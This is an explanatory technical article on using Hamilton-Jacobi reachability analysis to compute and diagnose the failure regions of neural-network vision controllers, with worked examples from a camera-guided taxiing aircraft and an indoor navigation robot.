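# Reachable sets for finding the failure regions of learned vision-based controllers

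## What is a failure region, and what is a reachable set?

A vision-based controller is software that turns camera images into steering, braking or flight commands, usually with a neural network. It can control drones, indoor robots, self-driving cars and taxiing aircraft. Checking such a controller is hard because a single colour image can hold hundreds of thousands of numbers. Nobody can list every image the camera might produce, and a network that does well on most of them may be badly wrong on a few. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, searches a much smaller space of starting situations, each described by the robot's position, heading and speed. It computes the controller's failure region, which is the set of starting situations from which the robot, under this controller, goes on to crash or leave its allowed area.

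### A camera inside a loop

The robot, its camera and its controller form a closed loop. At any moment the robot has a state x, the few numbers that describe its physical situation. The camera S turns that state into an image, I = S(x, d), where d stands for the surroundings, such as the time of day or the cloud cover. The controller π turns the image into a command, u = π(I). The dynamics f, which are the robot's equations of motion, turn state and command into a rate of change, and the state that results produces the next image. Written as one line, the loop is

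x′ = f(x, π(S(x, d))).

If the surroundings are held fixed, the right-hand side depends only on x. Each starting state then has exactly one trajectory, so we can sort starting states into those that lead to failure and those that do not.

The loop is also why a wrong network output does not always make the robot fail. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives the example of a fast drone, for which the same prediction error can be catastrophic near a wall and harmless in an empty hallway. Perception error, the gap between the network's estimate of the state and the true state, describes only one component. Whether it leads to a system-level failure depends on the whole loop, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving and whether the controller corrects the mistake as later images arrive. Tests that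 search for the images with the largest errors can therefore find many harmless errors and miss smaller ones that cause failures.

### The taxiing aircraft

Most of the methods in this field have been tested on the same example, an aircraft that steers itself down a runway by camera. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) presents a Berkeley team's analysis of the original network, TaxiNet, which Boeing supplied. TaxiNet uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) presents an academic version of the problem, in which a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County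 International Airport and the controller gets one image per second. Networks of very different sizes have since been called TaxiNet. Some take greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels, while the one that Chakraborty and Bansal studied takes colour images of 360 × 200.

The state has three parts: the cross-track position p in metres from the centreline, the down-track position y along the runway, and the heading θ, which is zero when the aircraft points straight down the runway. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, write the motion as

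p′ = 5 sin θ,  y′ = 5 cos θ,  θ′ = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂),

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates. The network only estimates, and a fixed rule does the steering. Down-track position has no effect on the sideways motion in these equations, but it does change what the camera sees, so it has to stay in the state.

The tangent comes from how the wheels steer the aircraft. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), the expression −0.74p − 0.44θ is a steering angle φ, and the aircraft turns at a rate of (v/L) tan φ. The speed v is 5 m/s and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m, so the factor v/L is 1 and drops out.

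Two details matter for reproducing the published results. The angle inside the tangent is in degrees, although the resulting turning rate is in radians per second. Converting the angle to radians multiplies the first gain, −0.74, by π/180 and gives about −0.013, the value in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025). The second gain stays at −0.44 because the heading is also converted to radians. If −0.74 were used with radians, an aircraft 8 m off centre and pointing straight ahead would steer further outward. The equation for p in Chakraborty and Bansal's 2022 paper also has a misprinted cosine, which would make an aircraft pointing straight down the centreline slide sideways at 5 m/s. Their 2024 paper has the correct sine.

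### Failure set, failure region, value function

The failure set F contains the states that count as failures in themselves. For this runway, those are the states with |p| ≥ 10 m, where the aircraft is at or past the edge. The set depends on which safety requirement is chosen. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, which gives a far larger failure set.

Write ξₓ(τ) for the state that the closed loop has reached τ seconds after starting from x. The failure region over a time horizon T is then

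{ x : ξₓ(τ) ∈ F for some τ between 0 and T }.

Control theorists call this set a backward reachable tube, or BRT, of the failure set. A plain yes or no for each start throws away information, though, and it is awkward to compute with. So they describe the failure set by a signed distance l(x), here 10 − |p|, which is positive on the runway and negative off it, and define the value function

V(x) = the smallest l(ξₓ(τ)) for τ between 0 and T.

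V is the closest the aircraft comes to the edge within the time horizon. If the aircraft crosses the edge, V is negative, and its magnitude is the furthest the aircraft goes past it. The failure region is the set of starting states where V is zero or less. Solving a partial differential equation gives V for all starting states at once. A longer horizon can enlarge the failure region but never shrink it, because the aircraft has more time to fail. Published horizons for the taxiing problem range from 10 to 20 seconds.

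### One start, two outcomes

If an aircraft starts 8 m from the centreline with its nose pointing 20° outward, we can compute its path over a 10-second horizon by stepping the equations forward in small increments.

With perfect perception, the aircraft at first drifts outward at 1.7 m/s while the steering rule turns it back at about 15° per second. After 1.9 seconds it is parallel to the centreline, 9.42 m out. It then moves back to about 3 m off centre by the end of the horizon. The value function at this starting state is V = 10 − 9.42 = +0.58 m.

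Now let the network report a position 8 m lower than the true one throughout, with the heading still correct. At the start it reports an aircraft exactly on the centreline. The position term in the steering rule vanishes, only the heading term is left, and the initial turn drops to about 9° per second. The aircraft crosses the runway edge after 1.7 seconds with its nose still 8° outward, and it gets as far as 10.75 m. V is now −0.75 m, and the starting state belongs to the failure region of this controller. (The equations treat the camera as continuous. If the controller instead takes one image per second and holds its steering in between, as in the original benchmark, the aircraft peaks at 9.2 m in the first case and leaves the runway after 1.9 seconds in the second.)

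The same 8 m error has a much smaller effect from some other starting states. If an aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the network estimates its position 8 m too low, the aircraft drifts sideways until the estimate is zero. It settles 8 m off centre, 2 m inside the runway edge. This is a failure by Boeing's 1.5 m standard but not by the runway-edge standard. An aircraft can also fail without any perception error. If it starts 9.5 m off centre, pointing 12° outward, the steering rule lets it drift to 10.08 m, just past the runway edge, even with a perfect network.

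### Sets and tubes, forward and backward

In the faulty case, the model aircraft leaves the runway but later returns. The rule steers it toward the place where the reading is zero, so it drifts back over the edge after about 8 seconds and is 9.4 m from the centreline at 10 seconds. Checking its position only at 10 seconds would miss this failure. In their tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) distinguish between a backward reachable set and a backward reachable tube. The set contains the states from which the system is in the target at exactly the final time, while the tube contains the states from which it enters the target at any time within the horizon. The tube is the one to compute for safety.

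Reachability also runs in the other direction. The forward reachable set starts from a set X₀ of initial states and collects where they can lead:

{ ξₓ(t) : x ∈ X₀ }.

If this set does not touch F at any time t up to the horizon, every start in X₀ is safe. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, proves that for a system with no free inputs, such as a robot under a fixed controller, either forward or backward analysis can determine whether this is so. In practice the two differ because programs must approximate the sets. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where in its starting area it begins. A forward method that wraps all future positions in a single convex shape includes the obstacle between the two routes, so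 it cannot certify the robot even though the robot is safe. Rober and colleagues instead work backward from the obstacle to find the states that lead into it, and none of those lies in the starting area. A backward tube is also useful for finding failures because it maps every bad start at once, with no need to pick X₀ beforehand.

Staying out of trouble is often only half of the task. A reach-avoid tube adds a goal set G and contains the states from which the system arrives in G without having failed on the way:

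{ x : ξₓ(s) ∈ G for some s ≤ T, and ξₓ(τ) ∉ F for all τ ≤ s }.

This definition of the reach-avoid tube is for a fixed controller. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a controller that can choose its commands against the worst disturbance, and distinguishes the tube (in the goal by the final time) from the smaller reach-avoid set (in the goal at the final time). A state outside the failure region may also lie outside the reach-avoid tube. For example, an aircraft that starts 8 m off centre and parallel to the runway, with a reading 8 m too low, gets no steering command. It keeps rolling 8 m from the centreline indefinitely, so it neither fails nor gets closer to the centre.

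### One name for two tubes

So far, the tube has been the set of states from which a fixed controller fails. Much of the reachability literature uses the same name for the set of states from which no controller could avoid failure. Bansal and colleagues introduce the backward reachable set of an unsafe target as the states that could lead to a collision "despite the best possible control actions". Lin and colleagues first define the BRT as the states from which, for every sequence of commands, some disturbance drives the system into F. They then compute the tube of a fixed taxiing controller and call it a BRT too. When the set is defined over all controllers, the value function includes a maximum over all permitted commands, so V is the largest margin any controller could have achieved.

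We can calculate the gap between the two tubes for the taxiing aircraft if we assume, for illustration, that it can turn at no more than 20° per second and that nothing disturbs it. The best possible controller then turns the aircraft inward at this limit until it is parallel to the centreline. During the turn, the aircraft drifts outward by (5/ω)(1 − cos θ) metres, where ω is the turning limit in radians per second (0.349) and θ is the initial outward heading. The value functions compare as follows.

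| Start | Taxiing rule with perfect perception | Best possible controller |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m out, 20° outward | +0.58 m | +1.14 m |
| 9.5 m out, 12° outward | −0.08 m | +0.19 m |
| 9.5 m out, 20° outward | −0.80 m | −0.36 m |

From the middle start, the steering rule causes the failure, and a better rule would prevent it. From the last start, every sequence of commands ends in failure, so it makes no sense to count that state against the network. If every sequence of commands from a state fails, then so does the one this controller issues. The best-controller tube therefore lies inside the failure region of every controller with the same limits, and no repair can make that region smaller than the tube.

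The papers' wording can hide the difference. Chakraborty and Bansal define their BRT for a fixed policy, but a few lines later they describe it as the states "from which entering into the target set cannot be avoided". That is true only while the same policy stays in control. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), a backward reachable tube can also be defined for a goal, in which case being inside it is desirable. The papers also differ on how to classify states where the value function is exactly zero. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) counts failure as avoidable there, while Lin and colleagues count these states as failures.

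Some authors have coined separate names for the different sets. Rober and colleagues call the states from which a particular network leads into the target a backprojection set. Their backreachable set is the larger set of states from which *some* permitted command leads there. Mitchell calls tubes minimal when every input must lead to the target and maximal when one input is enough. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), the most recent of these works, distinguishes a "losing set" of states that no continuation can rescue from the states reachable under the current controller. The term *failure region* is also unambiguous, since it always refers to one given controller.

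The distinction also affects the choice of method. Either forward or backward analysis can show that a fixed controller is safe, but Mitchell proves that only the backward tube always gives the right answer about whether a safe command exists. Backward sets for separate instants can give the wrong answer because a command may carry the system through the unsafe states and out the other side, as when the aircraft in the earlier example left the runway and came back.

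### Erring on a known side

Computing exact tubes is infeasible for almost any system that contains a neural network, so programs compute approximations. An approximation's value as evidence depends on whether it includes too much or leaves something out. An over-approximation R̄ of a true set R satisfies R ⊆ R̄, so it contains all of R and possibly more. *BURNS* (2025) defines an under-approximation as a subset of the true set.

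Only an over-approximation R̄ of the failure region R can prove safety, because a start outside R̄ is also outside R and so cannot fail. A start inside R̄ may be a real failure, or it may be included only because R̄ is larger than R. Katz and colleagues interpret their taxiing results this way. They divide the state space into small cells, compute every command the network might give in each cell, and follow all the cells that could come next. A cell is certainly safe if no chain of cells from it leaves the runway, and the result for any other cell is inconclusive. Every state in an under-approximation of the failure region is a real failure, but the set may miss other states that fail, so it cannot prove safety. Proving that an aircraft will reach the centre of the runway requires an under-approximation of the states that reach it, so that every state in the set really gets there. *Stochastic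 World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore uses an over-approximation of the states that can reach the unsafe set and an under-approximation of those that reach the goal.

Many computed failure regions can miss failing states and include safe ones. Chakraborty and Bansal, for example, evaluate the controller only at the points of a grid and call the result an approximate backward reachable tube (BRT). It is a good guide to where failures lie, but it does not prove that the remaining states are safe.

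## How can failing states be computed when no formula gives the camera image?

Whether a starting state belongs to the failure region depends on every image the camera takes along the way, and no formula gives those images. A runway's appearance from a wing camera depends on paint, shadows and cloud, and the only way to get the picture for a particular state is to take it or render it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that formal verification needs a map from states to images that can be applied to whole sets of states, which a real camera does not provide. Chakraborty and Bansal built their method on an established family of grid-based programs, which need the controller's command only at the grid points. A photorealistic simulator can render an image for each of those points.

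### Working backward from the final moment

As before, l(x) is the signed distance to the failure set. To compute backward in time, the value function needs a clock. Let V(x, t) be the smallest l along the trajectory that is at x at time t and runs until the final time T:

V(x, t) = the smallest l(ξ(τ)) for τ between t and T.

The V(x) of the previous section is V(x, 0). At t = T, the robot has no time left to move, so V(x, T) = l(x). The computation can start from these values, which require no images.

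Now go back by a short time δ. In that time the robot moves from x to x⁺ = x + δ f(x, u), where u is the command that the controller issues at x. The robot is closest to failure either at once or at some point after the step. The smallest distance is l(x) in the one case and V(x⁺, t + δ) in the other, so, up to a small error for what happens within the step,

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x⁺, t + δ) }.

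A program applies this rule at every grid point, steps back in time by another δ, and repeats until it has covered the horizon. Each update reuses the value already stored for x⁺, so the program never has to follow a trajectory to its end.

### Three updates by hand

Suppose a vehicle can stand at seven positions, from 0 to 6 m from the centre of a path whose edge is at 5 m, so that l = 5 − p. In every time step, a camera-based controller moves it by a whole number of metres. From 1 m and 2 m, the controller correctly steers inward. From 3 m outward, a painted stripe throws off the network's estimate and the vehicle moves away from the centre. (At 6 m, the last grid point, it stays put.)

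| Position p (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in one step (m) | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| V at the final time (= l) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| V after one update | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| V after two updates | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| V after three updates | 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At 3 m, the value starts at 2, the vehicle's current distance from the edge. The controller moves the vehicle from 3 m to 4 m, so the first update gives min{2, 1} = 1. That update also lowers the value at 4 m to 0, so the second update gives min{2, 0} = 0 at 3 m, which places 3 m in the failure region. The region grows from {5, 6} to {4, 5, 6} and then to {3, 4, 5, 6}, and a fourth update would not change it.

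In a realistic problem x⁺ rarely lands exactly on a grid point, and the program has to estimate V there from the neighbouring points.

### The equation behind the updates

When δ is small, V(x⁺, t + δ) is close to V(x, t) + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V · f), where ∇V lists the slopes of V along each state variable. Put this into the update rule and subtract V(x, t) from both sides. Then divide the term with δ by δ, which does not affect whether the smaller of the two terms is zero. The result is

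min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality, the equation that Chakraborty and Bansal solve. Its Hamiltonian H is the rate at which V changes because the state is moving:

H(x, t) = ∇V(x, t) · f(x, π(S(x, d))).

At any state and time, at least one of the two terms is zero. If l − V is zero, the robot is as close to failure now as it will get within the horizon. If ∂V/∂t + H is zero, V stays constant along the trajectory because the robot has yet to come closest to failure.

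For the taxiing aircraft the Hamiltonian has three parts:

H = 5 sin θ · ∂V/∂p + 5 cos θ · ∂V/∂y + tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂) · ∂V/∂θ.

Only the last part involves the camera, through the estimates p̂ and θ̂. When the tube covers all possible controllers, the Hamiltonian contains a maximum over commands, and the program must solve that small optimisation at every grid point. A fixed controller already determines the command at each point, so no optimisation is needed.

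V can have kinks, where its slope changes abruptly and the equation has no meaning in the ordinary sense. Mathematicians therefore use a generalised solution that allows kinks, called the viscosity solution. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, set out to prove that the states where this solution is zero or less are exactly the backward reachable tube, even when a controller plays against a disturbance. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that the proof was missing a condition, namely that for any state and command, the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push fully left or fully right but nothing in between, and V is zero at a state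 from which the controller can still avoid the obstacle.

The correction doesn't affect this case, because a fixed controller and fixed surroundings leave no disturbance, and a single velocity is trivially a convex set. The theorem also requires a closed failure set, and |p| ≥ 10 m is closed. A harder assumption to meet is Lipschitz continuity, which means that the velocity changes continuously with the state and with limited steepness. The aircraft's equations of motion have this property for any fixed command, but the closed loop also contains a camera and a network, which may not.

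### The level-set method

The usual way to solve the equation numerically is the level-set method. The program stores V at the grid points, and the tube's boundary is where V is zero. Because the boundary isn't stored separately, the tube can split, merge or take any shape without special handling.

Mitchell and colleagues describe an implementation that estimates the slopes of V from differences between neighbouring grid points, using a weighted average that gives less weight to neighbours across a kink. It adds a little artificial smoothing, called Lax–Friedrichs dissipation, to keep the calculation stable. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) uses the same methods. After each time step, its program keeps the smaller of the old and new values at every grid point, so a state that has counted as failing continues to do so, as the definition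 of a tube requires. For a fixed controller in unchanging surroundings, keeping the smaller value has the same effect as taking the minimum with l(x).

The time step must also be small enough that information doesn't skip over grid points. Weekly and Bayen let the state cross at most three quarters of a cell per step.

### Replacing the camera with a table

This computation uses the velocity f(x, u) only at grid points, so Chakraborty and Bansal first use the simulator to render what the camera would see at each one. They feed each image to the network, pass the network's output through the steering rule, and store the resulting command. The solver can then look up the command for each grid state and treat the closed loop as a known velocity field. For the taxiing problem, they used the software documented in Mitchell's manual, *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods* (2007), which includes a routine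 for motion by a velocity field that the user provides.

The method places no restriction on the network's size or design, because the solver uses only the commands the network outputs. However, each command must depend only on the current state. If a controller averaged its last few images, the same position and heading could produce different commands, and the state would need extra variables to record the history.

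After the solver finishes, the images that lead to failure are those rendered at grid points where V is zero or less. Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. This computation requires no rendering. If a state fails only with the network's estimates, they attribute the failure to the vision system.

Keeping the table separate from the solver also avoids repeated rendering, although the paper does not discuss this. The images depend on the state and the surroundings, but not on the controller or the safety requirement. If an engineer replaces the 10 m runway-edge requirement with Boeing's 1.5 m, only l changes, so the engineer only has to rerun the solver. If the engineer retrains the network, the new network has to process the images, but it can use the stored ones.

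### The runway and the office

For the taxiing aircraft, the grid covers cross-track positions from −11 to 11 m, down-track positions from 100 to 250 m, and headings from −28° to 28°. Each range has 101 points, so neighbouring points are 0.22 m, 1.5 m and 0.56° apart. The X-Plane flight simulator rendered an image for each of the 1,030,301 grid points. Computing the commands, solving for the tube and identifying the failures took about 6.5 hours, mostly for rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal computed separate tubes for the morning and for 9 pm.

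The rate at which heading changes sets the time step on this grid. Near the grid's corners, the steering rule turns the aircraft at about 21° per second even with perfect perception, so the heading crosses a cell in 0.026 seconds. Under Weekly and Bayen's limit, a 10-second horizon needs at least 500 updates, all of which use the same table.

The second system is a wheeled robot that drives through offices to a goal position. Its five state variables are its two position coordinates, heading, forward speed and turning speed. The network takes a 224 × 224 colour image, the two speeds and the goal, and predicts a waypoint. A conventional planner then turns the waypoint into accelerations. The images come from a simulator built on scans of buildings at Stanford.

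Failure here means hitting furniture or a wall before reaching the goal, so Chakraborty and Bansal computed a reach-avoid tube. This needs a slightly different update. Let r(x) be positive inside the goal and zero or negative outside, and let R take the place of V:

R(x, t) = min{ l(x), max{ r(x), R(x⁺, t + δ) } }.

The maximum is positive if the robot is in the goal now or will get there safely later. The minimum then keeps R from being positive if the robot is touching an obstacle. The tube consists of the states where R is positive. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) uses this rule and adds a choice of command and an optional discount for later times. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) develops a continuous-time formulation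 for systems with competing inputs.

The office grid has 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 points, or about 24 million. The computation took about 6.5 days, of which 6 went to rendering and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal treat every state outside the tube as unsafe, including those from which the robot avoids collisions but runs out of time.

### How far the tube can be wrong

Even with exactly known dynamics, the solver makes some error. Mitchell and colleagues measured it on a three-dimensional pursuit problem between two vehicles, whose true boundary they could calculate. Across roughly 240,000 points on that boundary, the largest error was about one grid cell and the average was under 3% of a cell. A cell on the taxiing grid is 22 cm wide, so errors of this size would hardly matter for finding failures. However, the computed boundary can fall on either side of the true one. Mitchell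 and colleagues write that their schemes are "not designed to guarantee overapproximation", so a computed tube may leave out some failing states near its boundary.

Errors can also be larger. Weekly and Bayen's program produced four-dimensional tubes more than 7% smaller than those from an established program that uses nearly the same scheme. The programs differed in how much smoothing they added and in how they extended V beyond the edge of the grid. When both settings matched, the difference fell below 1%.

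The taxiing aircraft can also reach the edge of its grid, 250 m down the runway. An aircraft that starts at 210 m and rolls at 5 m/s can get there in 8 seconds. If the horizon is longer than 8 seconds, the result for this starting point depends partly on values the solver extrapolated.

The accuracy test by Mitchell and colleagues used smooth, known dynamics, so it could not show a problem that the camera-based controller adds. The solver in effect treats the command as changing gradually between grid points. In the seven-position example, the computed values are 3 at 2 m and −1 at 3 m, and no image has been rendered between those positions. A straight line between the two values gives +2.6 at 2.1 m, which looks very safe. But if the stripe already causes the network to err at 2.1 m, the vehicle moves to 3.1 m, 4.1 m and 5.1 m and is off the path after three steps, so the true value is −0.1.

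A network's output can change sharply in response to a small change in the image, and a rendered pixel changes abruptly when the edge of a marking crosses it. A misleading view can therefore occur only between grid points, where the table does not record it. The harm depends on whether the region that produces the misleading view is narrow along the runway or across it. An aircraft at 5 m/s crosses a 1.5 m stretch of runway in 0.3 seconds, and turning at 20° per second changes its heading by only 6° in that time. But an aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline can stay between the same two cross-track grid points for many seconds, with the network in error throughout.

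The office grid is coarser. If its 21 headings span a full circle, they are about 17° apart, and a robot heading halfway between two of them is more than 8° off from both. Over one metre of driving, that angle shifts the robot's position by about 15 cm, not much less than its 20 cm radius.

A finer grid would not remove the difference between the simulator and the world. The taxiing network learned from X-Plane images, and the table was also built from X-Plane images, so the tube describes the controller in the surroundings it was trained for. The table would not include changes in the commands caused by dirt on the lens, worn paint or a slightly bent camera mount.

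For these reasons the tube is an approximation, not an over-approximation. One simulated run from a flagged state shows whether the aircraft leaves the runway in the simulator, but the unflagged states can't be cleared as a group this way, because a safe run from one state doesn't show whether the states around it are safe.

### What a guarantee would require

A grid can give guarantees if the computation accounts for every state inside each cell. Tabbara and colleagues do this for systems that move in discrete steps. They simulate one step from the centre of a cell and draw a box around the result that contains the next state from anywhere in the cell. The box extends L times half the cell's width in each direction, where the Lipschitz constant L is the most that one step can multiply the distance between two states. The cell's value then depends on the worst value among the cells the box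 touches.

The seven-position example shows how imprecise this can be. Let each position be the centre of a cell 1 m wide. The stored commands imply that L is at least 3, because vehicles at 2 m and 3 m end up at 1 m and 4 m. Suppose L is 3.2. A vehicle in the cell around 2 m may then land up to 1.6 m from the 1 m mark, so it could reach 2.6 m, which is inside the cell around 3 m. From that cell it can leave the path. After three updates every cell counts as a possible failure, even the one at the centre, so the over-approximation is valid but useless. Smaller cells produce smaller boxes, so Tabbara and colleagues' algorithm keeps splitting the cells it cannot yet classify.

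For a vision-based controller, the main obstacle is finding L, which would have to cover the simulator, the network and the dynamics together. Sampling cannot supply it, because comparing two rendered images gives only a lower bound on the controller's steepness, and no number of images gives an upper bound on the steepness between samples. Known convergence theorems do not solve the problem either, since they also assume dynamics of limited steepness. Tabbara and colleagues cite one for a class of simple grid schemes, whose error bound shrinks with the square root of the time step, so halving the bound requires a step four times smaller.

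### Each dimension multiplies the cost

Every grid point needs an image, and the number of points is the product of the numbers along each dimension, so it grows exponentially as dimensions are added. Bansal and colleagues call this the "curse of dimensionality". Both of Chakraborty and Bansal's studies took roughly 0.02 seconds per grid point. At the taxiing study's rate, grids with 101 points along every dimension would take the following times.

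| State variables | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 million | 6.5 hours |
| 4 | 104 million | 27 days |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 7.6 years |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | about 760 years |

The five-dimensional office study was feasible only because it used a coarser grid, with about 1/440 as many points as the table's five-variable row. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions requires eight times as many images. It also requires about sixteen times as much work from the solver, because the time step has to shrink too.

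Faster solvers do little to help. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues described problems with four or five dimensions as slow but feasible. On a single workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen now solve a three-dimensional pursuit problem with 101 points per dimension in 0.1 seconds, and a four-dimensional one with 51 points per dimension in 0.22 seconds. They note that computation still grows exponentially with dimension. For a vision-based controller, solving the equation already took the smaller part of the time, so nearly all of the 6.5 hours would remain.

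Lighting and weather increase the computing time in the same way, even though they stay fixed during a run and the solver can handle each combination separately. Three times of day and two cloud conditions require six tables, which take about 39 hours to compute. Ten times of day, ten levels of cloud and five runways would require 500 tables and take 135 days. Chakraborty and colleagues say the 2022 study covered so few conditions because of this growth, and in 2024 they replaced the grid with a neural network.

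## What have failure regions shown about why vision-based controllers fail?

A computed tube shows which starting states end in failure, but not what goes wrong. Chakraborty and Bansal looked for the causes by hand. They started from the overall shape of the failure region, picked out suspicious states, and examined the images the camera would take from those states. In a few cases they also altered the images to see whether the failure would disappear.

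### From the shape of a region to a cause

Comparing the network with perfect perception separates vision failures from other failures. In the taxiing study, every state that fails with perfect perception also fails with the network. Chakraborty and Bansal expected this, but it isn't guaranteed, because a perception error can also prevent a failure. For example, an aircraft that starts 9.5 m out and heading 12° outward fails with perfect perception, as calculated earlier. If the network places it 4 m too far out, the steering rule turns it harder, and it avoids failure by getting no further than 9.95 m out.

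In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, the Berkeley team made the same comparison for Boeing's version of TaxiNet. They repeated the failed runs, this time giving the steering rule the true position and heading. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering rule.

Changes in the failure region along the runway give another clue. Down-track position affects only the camera images, so any difference between slices of the tube at 110 m, 160 m and 210 m comes from the images, apart from numerical error. The same is true of two tubes computed for conditions that differ only in the time of day.

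Such a comparison can identify a stretch of runway or a lighting condition, but not a particular object in the image. The analyst therefore simulates a run from a state in the suspicious area and looks at the images throughout the run, since the misleading one may not be the first. If something in the images looks misleading, the analyst can edit it out and repeat the run.

### The runway edge and the right-wing camera

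The network's extra failures cluster near the left and right edges of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal mapped its estimation error with the aircraft 160 m down the runway and found unusually large errors in much the same places, where the aircraft is close to an edge and points away from the centre. They attribute these errors to the images, which show only a small part of the runway from these states.

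Chakraborty and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 and added a second reason, that an aircraft so close to the edge can't turn back in time. Both reasons can apply, since no controller could recover from some of the starts near the edge. The comparison with perfect perception already excludes those starts, so the network does account for the remaining failures. The reason for its poor estimates there is less certain. A shortage of training images from these positions would produce a similar error map, and neither study tested the effect of the reduced view separately.

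With the network, the failure region is also larger on the right of the centreline, whereas with perfect perception it is symmetrical. The camera is on the right wing, so more of the runway is in view when the aircraft is on the left than when it is in the mirror-image position on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal show a pair of such images and conclude that the wider view helps the network locate the aircraft.

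This explanation is plausible, but it would be hard to test, because the network learned from images taken from the right wing and would need retraining if the virtual camera were moved to the left wing. It also does not account for the failure region at night, 190 m down the runway, which is especially large near the left edge, where the camera should have the better view.

### A painted marking at 110 metres

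In the morning slice at 110 m, the failure region is unusually large to the right of the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from a state in that area, the aircraft steered toward a painted strip at the side of the runway, as if it were the centreline, and ran off the runway.

They then covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch and ran the aircraft again from the same start. This time it stayed on the runway and completed its task. This diagnosis is the best supported in either study because the edit changed the outcome of the whole run, not just one estimate.

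At night the marking is almost invisible, the failure region in this area is smaller, and an aircraft from the same start taxies successfully. In a second test, Chakraborty and Bansal took the night-time image at that state and blended in the marking as it looks in the morning, at several strengths, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The error in the estimated position fell as the marking became dimmer.

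The daytime patch might have affected the network in some way unrelated to the marking, and the night-time test covers only one state and checks only the position estimate. The two tests are more convincing together, because removing the marking by day prevented the failure and adding it at night increased the error. A side effect of the editing could explain both results only if it helped in one case and harmed in the other.

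### Night, cloud and shadow

The controller does worse at night from some starting positions. At 190 m, the failure region near the left edge extends further at night than in the morning. An aircraft that starts in this area taxies successfully in the morning but leaves the runway at night. The centreline is clear in the morning images but hard to make out in the night ones. Darkness can therefore hide the line the controller needs as well as a marking that misleads it.

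The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the side marking. The two tubes show that the time of day makes the difference, because nothing else changed in the simulator. The faint centreline was identified as the cause by looking at the images, which is a judgement. Blending a brighter centreline into the night images would have tested this explanation, but Chakraborty and Bansal report no such test.

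On other runways, night can help for a different reason. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) computed 12 tubes covering three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions. They found views that precede a failure by day but not at night. They inferred by inspection that the runway lights, which are on at night, help the network locate the aircraft, and that yellow lines on one runway mislead it.

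Chakraborty and colleagues found similar failure regions on clear and overcast mornings. They attribute this to the software averaging neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network, which preserves lane markings but weakens the colour differences that clouds produce. The resulting images for the two conditions do look alike. The evening failure region is also close to the morning one, even though the aircraft's shadow falls within the camera's view in the evening.

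By contrast, the performance of Boeing's version depended on the type of cloud, and on clear afternoons it varied sharply as the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. When the Berkeley team switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Sensitivity to clouds and shadows in camera-guided taxiing therefore depends on the particular network and its training.

Both versions of the network failed where runways meet. Boeing's network veered off where another runway crosses and hides the centreline and edge markings. A retrained version of the network that Chakraborty and colleagues studied failed at a second airport, where another runway merges from the right.

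### The office robot

Bansal, Tolani and colleagues introduced the indoor controller in *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (2019). They trained it on scans of two buildings and tested it on 185 routes in a third, where it reached the goal without a collision about 81% of the time. A success rate doesn't show what the failed runs have in common. Chakraborty and Bansal looked for patterns among the states from which the robot hits something or never reaches its goal, which lie outside the reach-avoid tube.

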